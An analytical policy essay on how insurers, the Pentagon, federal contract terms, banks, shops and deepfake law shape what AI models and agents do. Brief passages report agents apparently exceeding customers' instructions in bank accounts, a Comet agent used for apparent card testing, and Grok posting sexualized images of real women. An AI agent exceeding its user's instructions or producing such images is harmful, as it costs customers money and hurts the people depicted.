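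Fenwick, by contrast, suggests that companies use captives to fill the gaps that AI exclusions leave. This may be sound advice for a company that can't buy cover elsewhere. But a developer that insures itself has no outsider checking its precautions, so the more companies follow this advice, the less outside insurers can regulate them.

A good deal of history supports the skeptics. Tomei and colleagues used cyber insurance as their model of how insurers can improve safety, but Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw a more pessimistic lesson from it in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). Trout summarizes the wider skeptical literature, including earlier work by Schwarcz. It describes insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, failed to work together on safety, and encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information.

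This could easily happen with AI. An insurer might ask whether an agent has a filter against harmful output, and the customer might truthfully say yes even if the filter hardly works. Testing the filter costs money, and a cheaper competitor may not bother. Insurers also can't simply reuse their cyber checklists. Hinton reports that Kenneally, whose company sells an alternative, claims standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92 percent of AI incidents.

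The evidence so far favors the skeptics' view of how insurers act when no law requires cover. Many insurers first responded to the new risk by filing exclusions, and some of the new cover comes without audits. Trout largely accepts this, which is why the proposal needs a law. The remaining disagreement is over whether compulsory insurance would make insurers inspect AI systems properly or just sell more policies, and no country's experience with AI can settle that yet.

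### Has an insurer changed what a deployed model does?

The closest thing to a documented case comes from an ElevenLabs customer. ElevenLabs says the customer built a voice agent to answer property questions around the clock and obtained AIUC-1 certification in four weeks. The process involved testing and "agent hardening" with help from ElevenLabs engineers, and made the agent safer and more secure. Limebear, an ElevenLabs employee, gives matching details and names the customer as Immobiliare.it, an Italian real estate site.

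If that account is accurate, a standard linked to insurance led a company to change a working agent. But neither article describes how the agent's behavior changed. It may have stopped revealing sellers' phone numbers, or it may just have become harder to trick in a test. ElevenLabs isn't a neutral source, because it sells the platform, helped write the standard's requirements for voice agents and uses the certificate in its marketing.

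The articles also don't say that an insurer demanded any change, or that Immobiliare.it bought a policy. A company might want the certificate only to reassure its customers, in which case the pressure would have come from the market for AI agents, not from insurers.

None of the accounts of AI exclusions and policies describes an insurer telling a developer to make a model refuse a particular request. The evidence that insurers influence what models will do is therefore far weaker than the evidence for card processors, studios or Apple. The ISO forms are a clear case of insurers withdrawing protection, but not of a model changing as a result.

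Some changes made to satisfy insurers may have gone unreported. An insurer can set its conditions in an application form or a private negotiation, and a developer that agrees has little reason to announce it. Civitai had to tell its users why their images had disappeared, but a company that lowers its agent's refund limit to get a cheaper policy doesn't have to tell anyone why.

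## Major customers: the Pentagon, Anthropic and federal contract terms

A large customer can influence an AI developer by threatening to take its business elsewhere. A government can also punish the developer in ways no private buyer could. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, drop its last two limits on how the military could use them. When Anthropic refused, the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude and invoked national security law to bar contractors from using it in military work.

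The dispute therefore involves both commercial pressure and government power. Any customer may refuse to buy a product because it dislikes the terms, and Anthropic never denied that the Pentagon could do so. But a private customer can't declare a supplier a threat to national security.

### The two limits

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out this background, most of which neither side disputes.

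The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and makes users accept a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, had looser safeguards and a looser usage policy. The safeguards could only record risk scores, which Anthropic couldn't see. The policy allowed work such as offensive cyber operations but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

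Those two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see how the department used Claude. The Pentagon was therefore demanding a change to the usage policy rather than the software, although Claude's training might still have led it to refuse some requests.

In the fall of 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop the last two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every departmental contract for AI services.

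### The ultimatum

On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic didn't agree by then, Hegseth said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military, the military's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

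Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth then announced the designation on X and said no company that did business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

That was a much bigger threat than losing a $200 million contract, because many companies that sell to the military also buy AI for other work. Hegseth was threatening revenue that had nothing to do with the disputed uses, much as a card processor does when it threatens to cut off all of a site's payments over one kind of image.

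The formal measures were narrower. They barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department but not for other customers, according to the D.C. Circuit's April *Order* (2026). Even so, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The refusal also had some commercial benefits. The judges cited a message in which Amodei told staff that the public saw the company as heroes and that its app was second in the App Store.

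The lawsuits revealed the department's reasons in unusual detail. In a four-page memo dated March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Yet on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." It is hard to believe the department was about to sign a contract with a company it thought might sabotage its systems. The email fits better with an attempt to punish Anthropic or force it to agree.

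### Two statutes and two answers

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the secretary exclude a risky supplier from national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security, gives similar powers over federal purchasing. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that the two designations were separate, which is why it could win one case and lose the other.

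| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| First ruling | March 26: judge suspends the designation | April 8: judges leave the exclusion in force during the case |
| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 |

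In April, the D.C. Circuit called the questions about the exclusion's legality "novel and difficult" and did not decide them. It considered the danger of judges managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict more serious than a financial risk to one company. The judges noted that the department relied on Anthropic for regular updates to a model with built-in safeguards.

In her August ruling, Judge Rita Lin in California found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. Updating Claude meant replacing the whole model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before deploying it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

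Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a proper hearing beforehand. Lin also found that the designation violated section 3252 and was arbitrary, but accepted that the department could choose whichever AI supplier it liked. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

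A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, criticizes the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Section 4713 defines a supply chain risk partly in terms of someone who might "manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that this covered only people with hostile intentions. The majority held that the word requires no bad motive, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

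Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deliberate subversion through deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing to enforce limits the department considers unreasonable.

The two courts interpreted different laws, and section 3252's reference to what "an adversary" may do probably made Anthropic's argument easier in California. But the courts also differed over how far to trust the department's judgment. For now, the September ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, despite Anthropic's victory in August.

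If the ruling stands, a usage policy can be enough to make a developer a security risk, even if the developer states the policy openly and cannot enforce it inside the military's systems. Developers with a lot of defense business would have a strong reason to drop their usage limits. Those with little would have less to fear, because an exclusion under section 4713 bars them only from government work.

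In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive. Appeals courts turn down most requests of this kind, so three cases are weak evidence for the prediction.

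### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The best argument for the Pentagon is that elected governments should decide which lawful weapons and methods a military uses. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither can easily overrule a company's terms of service. A commander also needs to know before an operation whether a tool will be available. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects that a company creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a tool the military depends on.

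Michael gave an example of that uncertainty in a statement to the court. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If so, an officer with minutes to respond to an attack might have had to wait for a company executive to answer the phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military operations beyond the usage limits.

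Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier may refuse to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe. Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. A developer is well placed to judge this because it has seen how its models fail. A mistake by an autonomous weapon could kill people before anyone noticed.

Amodei's argument about surveillance was different: he said AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That may well be true, but it is a good reason for Congress to change the law, and it doesn't show that Anthropic should decide the matter for everyone. Anthropic needed to show only that it could refuse to take part itself, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

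The government can decide what the military will do while each developer decides what it will sell, as long as the government has somewhere else to buy. The Pentagon's argument would be much stronger if every capable developer imposed the same limits, because a few companies would then be setting military policy. But Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. By this account, the department had alternatives to Anthropic and could have protected itself by not renewing the contract.

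### What OpenAI agreed to

Hours after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, one of those vendors, OpenAI, announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes but said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. The passages it published relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy. Critics asked what the limits added, since the Pentagon already had to obey the law and could rewrite its own policy.

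In a leaked message to Anthropic's staff, quoted in Lin's ruling, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was attacking a competitor that had just replaced Anthropic, but many of OpenAI's users were also angry, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

OpenAI changed the terms within days. In early March Altman said the contract would state that the department would not intentionally use OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a further agreement to use it. Altman admitted that the company had rushed the original announcement.

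The public criticism probably caused these changes, given their timing and Altman's admission. But because the ban applies to surveillance done "intentionally," it doesn't clearly cover one of Amodei's worries, that an AI system might collect more information about Americans than its user meant to.

OpenAI has published only extracts from the contract. Outsiders can't tell how the parties would settle a disagreement over what counts as surveillance, or which requests the military's version of the model refuses, so they can't judge how much OpenAI's limits differ in practice from the two that Anthropic wanted. According to press reports in February, xAI had also accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work, but its contract isn't public either.

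### The clause against refusals

On March 6, a week after Trump's order, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed contract terms that would have settled the same question for much of the civilian government. The GSA negotiates contracts that other agencies use to buy goods and services. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let the government use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited the system from refusing to produce output because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

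Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discusses the draft alongside the Anthropic dispute. The similar wording suggests a common policy, but there is no direct evidence that the dispute led to the clause, which was dated February.

The refusal rule mainly covered usage policies, system prompts and filters. If an agency asked a chatbot to build profiles of named people, for example, the vendor could no longer rely on a usage policy that prohibited this, because the clause overrode any conflicting terms. The vendor would also have to remove any filter or line in the system prompt that blocked the request.

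But the draft said the rule should not be read to require retraining the model or altering its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A vendor apparently wouldn't have had to change a model that had learned in training to decline such requests. This exception was strange, since developers also choose what to train a model to refuse. It would have given them a reason to build their limits into the model, where outsiders find them hardest to inspect. An agency and a vendor could also have agreed to change the rule for a particular order.

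Contractors objected, and the GSA extended the comment period to April 3. On June 17 it published a revised draft that dropped both the refusal rule and the "any lawful" license, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Under the new draft, the government could use only the commercially available features it needed, for the purposes set out in the contract. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) also describes the narrower license as a retreat from the earlier draft.

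The GSA asked for another round of comments, due by August 3, and released the final wording at the end of September. Neither Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) nor the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists a return of the refusal rule among the changes. The final clause takes precedence over conflicting vendor terms, but this matters less for refusals if the clause doesn't forbid them.

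### Neutrality and the power to suspend

The clause can still influence what a model says. A 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and all three versions of the clause were meant to carry out the order.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals based on vendor policy | Forbidden | Ban removed | No reported return |
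| Duty to make the model truthful or objective | "Commercial efforts" | Contractor must "ensure" it | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Ban on encoding ideology | Yes, naming diversity, equity and inclusion | Yes, without naming them | Language mostly removed |
| Government's power to suspend use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's costs if dismissed for cause | Reasonable decommissioning costs | Capped at a percentage set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

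The final duty covers how the contractor designs, trains and configures a model, so it reaches further into development than the abandoned rule on refusals. A vendor whose model gave slanted answers to factual questions might have to change its training. But "reasonable efforts" is a fairly forgiving standard, and the instruction to prioritize accuracy and admit uncertainty is one most developers would accept anyway.

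The vaguer parts are more worrying. The government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that phrase could mean very different things to different people. An official who disliked a chatbot's answers on climate change could suspend it without proving that the answers were wrong. Vendors might then make their models blander to avoid trouble, just as stores removed lawful games because they couldn't tell what Mastercard would tolerate. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter final text leaves less room for political abuse than the drafts did, but still leaves some.

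### How much the comments mattered

The public comments were probably the main reason the GSA changed its draft terms, although the agency never explained each change. Pullin and colleagues had warned contractors in March about the refusal rule and the broad license, and the GSA dropped both after the first comment period. They write that the June draft visibly addressed commenters' most significant concerns.

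The second round changed the text too. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, proposed a three-part test for what information about the government's use of AI deserved protection, and the final definition closely resembles her test. Nvidia argued that obligations should depend on who handles government data, and the GSA limited the duties it passes down to subcontractors accordingly. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir and Microsoft also objected to the June draft. Palantir wanted the GSA to withdraw the draft, but the GSA did not.

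Civil liberties groups and several companies objected to the "unbiased AI principles", most of which the GSA then cut. Civitai's users, by contrast, never saw the conditions set by the site's payment processor and had no way to comment on them.

The GSA adopted the clause through a class deviation, a departure from its own purchasing regulations that takes effect without a completed rulemaking. *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), the GSA's June notice, had left open whether a formal rule or a deviation would come next. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, and the GSA planned to add it to its main catalog of contracts on November 6. A formal rulemaking with another comment period is due to follow, but the GSA has not announced the dates. Until then, it can also withdraw the clause without a rulemaking.

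### What other customers have obtained

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, is the clearest case of a customer getting a model to do more. In 2025 the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to let the CDC use the model as suited its mission and expertise. By January 2026 Anthropic described the problem as almost resolved.

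The record doesn't show which prompts Claude had refused or which layer Anthropic changed, but the CDC got the change without an ultimatum. Its request was easy to grant because a disease agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous germs, and a member of the public may not. Anthropic could relax a restriction for one customer and keep the principle behind it, whereas the Pentagon was asking it to abandon a principle.

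The CDC is also a public body. A hospital might ask for much the same thing if a chatbot refused to discuss lethal drug doses with its doctors, and so might a bank if a model wouldn't help its fraud team study scams. These buyers have ordinary commercial leverage over any developer that wants their business.

Private buyers have had a more visible influence on how developers handle data. In 2023 JPMorgan Chase and other banks restricted their employees' use of ChatGPT, and Samsung banned it after staff pasted in confidential source code. That August, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for companies and promised not to train its models on their business data. Fear of losing such customers very likely contributed to the promise, which did not cover what ChatGPT would say.

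Many private buyers can restrict a model themselves without pressing the developer. A school can use its own system prompt to tell an AI tutor to refuse to write essays, and a bank can add a filter that blocks investment advice. Customers need the developer's help mainly when they want to loosen its usual restrictions or change the model's training.

The public evidence that banks, schools, hospitals and device makers have changed how models behave is therefore weak. It probably understates their influence because, like insurers, they usually negotiate in private. The Pentagon's demands became public because the two sides argued in the press and then in court. The CDC's request became known only because government lawyers mentioned it in the same case.

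Federal contracts may also lead private companies to pass government pressure on to AI developers. Many contractors build their services on another company's model, and the GSA clause makes them responsible for overseeing subcontractors that handle government data. Pullin and colleagues advised contractors to talk to their AI suppliers about built-in moderation policies and to record requests that models decline. A private customer worried about losing its federal contract could then complain about a model's refusals to a developer that has never signed one.

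## Shops, banks and AI shopping agents

An AI agent that shops for someone depends on companies that may have no contract with its developer. The shop has to let the agent in, and the customer's bank has to approve the payment. Amazon has been trying since 2025 to keep out a shopping agent made by Perplexity, an AI company. In November 2026 JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, was refusing purchases by agents that used card numbers its customers had given them. Neither company needed the developer to change its model, because an agent that can't log in or pay can't buy anything, whatever its model is trained to do.

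### How an agent buys something

Perplexity's agent, the Assistant, is part of its web browser, Comet. Suppose a user asks it to buy a kettle on Amazon.

1. The user logs in to Amazon through Comet, so the Assistant can work inside the user's account.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next, according to the court opinion quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).
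3. It repeats this until it has found a kettle and put it in the basket.
4. It goes to the checkout and pays, perhaps with a card saved in the account.

Amazon can block the agent at any of these steps if it can recognize it. The easiest way to recognize an agent is to read the user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser identifies itself to each site. If an agent uses the same string as an ordinary browser, Amazon has to guess from the visitor's behavior whether it is an agent.

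At the checkout, the shop's bank sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the customer's card. The issuing bank can decline it. The network can set the rules both banks follow for purchases by agents.

### Amazon's demands

Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent.

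In October 2025 Amazon sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter, in which it accused Perplexity's Comet software of using the store without identifying itself, making shopping worse for customers and breaking computer misuse laws (Payment Expert, 2026). Perplexity replied that its software was an extension of the user's own choices and accused Amazon of bullying.

Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent that obeyed both rules could compare prices but couldn't log in to a customer's account to buy anything. The identification rule is reasonable, but together the two rules effectively ban outside agents from making purchases.

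### What the courts decided

Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 law against hacking, and under a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains.

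On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney held that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission, even though Comet's users had given theirs. She relied on *Power Ventures*, a case Facebook won against a company that had logged in to Facebook with users' consent. Her injunction barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon and required the company to destroy the data it had collected there, according to Search Engine Journal. The injunction never took effect, because Chesney and then the appeals court put it on hold, as Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) recount.

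The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction on August 4. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's central point, that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person". The court therefore reasoned that the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers with the tool's help. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a civil one, and the judges worried that Amazon's reading of it could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for using an agent.

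The judges also thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, and the rest of the case goes back to Chesney.

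*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) overstates the ruling when it concludes that shops now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". The judges considered two statutes on an early record and declined to say whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways. They also said Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. The ruling doesn't require Amazon to admit Comet, so Amazon can keep trying to detect the agent or close the accounts of people who use it. But closing accounts would mean losing those customers' business.

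The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against a company whose software helped brokers buy up scarce tickets. Amazon might do better with similar theories. The ruling on Comet also depended on the browser running on the user's own computer. A developer that ran the browser on its own servers might find it harder to argue that only the user had visited the shop.

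### JPMorgan's block

On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let just any outside agent into customers' accounts, because this was "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the bank blocks agents that try to log in with a customer's details. The bank still lets customers share their data through open banking providers, companies such as Plaid that connect bank accounts to other apps, so an agent can read a customer's balance but can't pay a bill. By October 19, four of the biggest US banks had adopted much the same position, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

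The *Wall Street Journal* revealed on November 13 that JPMorgan was stopping AI agents from shopping with its credit cards if the customer had simply given the agent the card number. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. JPMorgan was thus stricter about cards than some of the banks that had joined it in protecting accounts.

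Chase customers can still let an agent pay by linking their card to a digital wallet such as Stripe's Link, according to Yicai's *摩根大通洽谈AI企业，实现个人智能体直接调用银行卡支付* (2026). The December article also lists giving the agent the card number as an option. Either the block is incomplete or the article describes methods that customers try but that may not work.

Stripe gives the agent a one-time virtual card. Shops complain that the card counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept. If a shop pays 2 percent on a consumer card and 3 percent on a commercial one, its fee on a $300 purchase rises from $6 to $9. JPMorgan's block therefore helps Stripe and rival banks, but does some harm to shops and to customers who want to use their Chase card.

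JPMorgan loses the fees on the purchases it refuses, but it gains bargaining power. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Talks With LLMs to Embed Cards in AI Agents* (2026) reports that by December 7 the bank was in talks with leading technology companies about building Chase cards into their agents. Something similar had happened with customer data. In July 2025 a JPMorgan employee complained in a memo that data-sharing firms were "massively taxing our systems", and by September the bank had a deal with Plaid, according to Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan’s Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025).

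### How card networks recognize an agent

The card networks want agents to prove who they are. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent attaches a cryptographic signature when it deals with a shop, according to American Banker's *Banks need to be at the table*. In a typical system of this kind, the developer uses a secret key to produce the signature, and the shop checks it with a matching public key. The signature is harder to fake than a user-agent string, which anyone can copy, because forging it requires the secret key.

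American Express sets three conditions in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*:

- The developer must register the agent, because only verified agents may make purchases on the network.
- The customer must link a card to that agent.
- The customer can set limits on what the agent may spend and what it may buy.

In April 2026 American Express also promised to cover purchases when an agent gets something wrong (Kubinec, 2026, *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*). It can make that promise more easily than Visa because it issues most of its own cards and doesn't need thousands of banks to agree. Mastercard has its own scheme, Agent Pay.

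The bank that issued the card, like the shop, has to know that an agent is buying. In January the financial technology company FIS launched a product that gives banks information about the agent alongside the card details. American Banker doubts that any one of these approaches will be enough, since agents will work across many AI platforms, shops, banks and networks.

A signature shows who made an agent, but not whether the agent will buy what the customer asked for. The networks already influence what shops may sell, and registration also gives them a say in which agents can make purchases. A small developer that a network turned away would have no obvious place to appeal except the network itself.

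### Whether developers changed their agents

There is no public sign that Perplexity changed Comet to satisfy Amazon. It refused to identify the agent, and no court order took effect. Amazon's letter achieved much less than Disney's letter to Character.AI, probably because Perplexity's main product was at stake and the company had a respectable legal defense.

Meta has moved closer to what banks want. In September 2026 it launched Muse, an agent that can read a user's finances through Plaid. Fortune asked what would happen if more banks blocked agents. Meta declined to answer, but said it was developing a standard called Poppy with Sierra, an AI customer service company. Poppy covers how an agent identifies itself to a company and gets the customer's permission. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, says some of the banks that block agents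 are helping to design Meta's official method of access. The blocks give Meta a strong reason to finish Poppy, but Meta would have needed something similar anyway, since shops can't easily deal with agents they can't identify.

### Security or competition

Shopping agents pose real security risks, since an agent given a bank password can access everything the password opens. In September six large banks warned that these agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*). HUMAN Security, which sells bot-detection tools, describes a Comet agent that tried to add eleven different cards to one shop account over two days. This looks like card testing, in which a thief tries stolen cards to see which still work.

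But that case involved a suspected criminal using an agent. The evidence that agents disobey honest customers is weaker. Axios reported in October that some agents in bank accounts appeared to have exceeded their instructions, but Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

Even rare mistakes could be expensive for a bank. If it kept $4.50 from each $300 purchase, one refund that it couldn't recover from the shop would wipe out its income from about 67 purchases.

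Shops and banks also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. Perplexity says Amazon wants to protect its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). This is plausible, because an agent looking for the cheapest kettle doesn't need ads. Banks fear customers will open an AI app instead of the bank's own, according to Daniela Hawkins of the consultancy Capco in American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*. JPMorgan planned to test its own AI travel agent for consumers by the end of 2026, according to EMARKETER's *JPMorgan's AI ambitions hinge on a familiar banking asset*.

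A company concerned only about security should be willing to accept a safe agent from someone else. Amazon's terms keep even agents that identify themselves out of customers' accounts, so security alone doesn't explain those terms. JPMorgan seems willing to accept outside agents on terms it has negotiated, which fits either a concern about security or a wish to control the market.

Less restrictive rules are possible. In August the German bank Scalable Capital let customers connect ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to their investment accounts. The assistants could prepare trades but couldn't make payments or withdraw money, and the customer had to approve each trade.

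### Which laws apply

No US statute written for shopping agents settles these disputes. According to a Reuters report on Stockopedia, Judge John Hinderaker, one of the three judges who heard Amazon's case, said the CFAA was "not really built" for AI. After the August ruling, a shop's terms of service matter more than the CFAA for an agent like Comet, at least in the western states.

Regulation E, a federal rule on electronic payments, limits what bank customers can lose to unauthorized transfers. But it generally doesn't protect a customer who gave another person the means to make the transfer, unless the customer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. Beliūnas argues that sharing a password with an agent can therefore shift the loss from the bank to the customer. It is unclear whether an agent counts as a person under the rule. If the agent is only a tool, as the Ninth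 Circuit held under the CFAA, the bank could argue that the customer made the payment, and the customer might still bear the loss.

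## Public law on the same behavior: sexual deepfakes

Card processors and Apple had pushed AI companies to restrict sexual deepfakes, and lawmakers have also written several rules for them. Since May 2025, publishing a realistic sexual deepfake without the depicted person's consent has generally been a federal crime in the United States. In December 2026, the EU banned undressing tools and image generators that lack adequate safeguards against being used as such tools. British and EU regulators opened investigations of X in January 2026, but neither had announced a decision by the autumn.

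### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed quickly for a federal law. Senators introduced it on January 16, 2025, according to AGORA's *TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025)*, an entry in an archive of AI laws. The Senate passed it on February 13, the House passed it on April 28, and President Trump signed it on May 19. The criminal provisions took effect immediately. Platforms had a year to prepare, so their duty to remove images began on May 19, 2026 (National Law Review, 2026).

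Part of that speed came from limited debate. The Senate passed the bill without amendment by unanimous consent, according to Tech Policy Press, so senators didn't have to record their votes. The House used suspension of the rules, which limits debate and bars floor amendments. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) recounts how Congress had failed for years to pass similar bills, including the SHIELD Act in 2023 and the DEFIANCE Act in 2024.

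The final text, the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), makes it a crime to "knowingly publish" certain intimate images of an identifiable person online. It covers real photographs and "digital forgeries", which are computer-made images that a reasonable person couldn't tell from real ones. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must show four things:

- The person did not consent to its publication.
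- The person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting.
- What it shows is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

The Act's removal duties apply to "covered platforms", meaning public sites and apps that mainly host users' material or that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. Anyone who appears in such an image can send the platform a signed removal request. The platform must then remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The FTC enforces these duties.

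The Act doesn't restrict what an AI model may generate. It covers only publishing forgeries and threatening to publish them, although AGORA's summary says it prohibits using AI to "create or distribute" them. Someone who uses a private chat with Grok to undress a colleague in a photo and keeps the result to themselves has not broken this law. The law is less clear when Grok's public account posts the picture at a user's request, because the Act doesn't explain whether the user or xAI has "knowingly" published it.

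Many of Grok's pictures probably fell outside the Act. Its definition of an intimate image, taken from a 2022 law, requires the image to show exposed private parts or sexual activity, and many of the pictures showed women in bikinis. When Grok posted millions of sexualized images that winter, platforms also didn't have to remove anything under the Act for more than four months.

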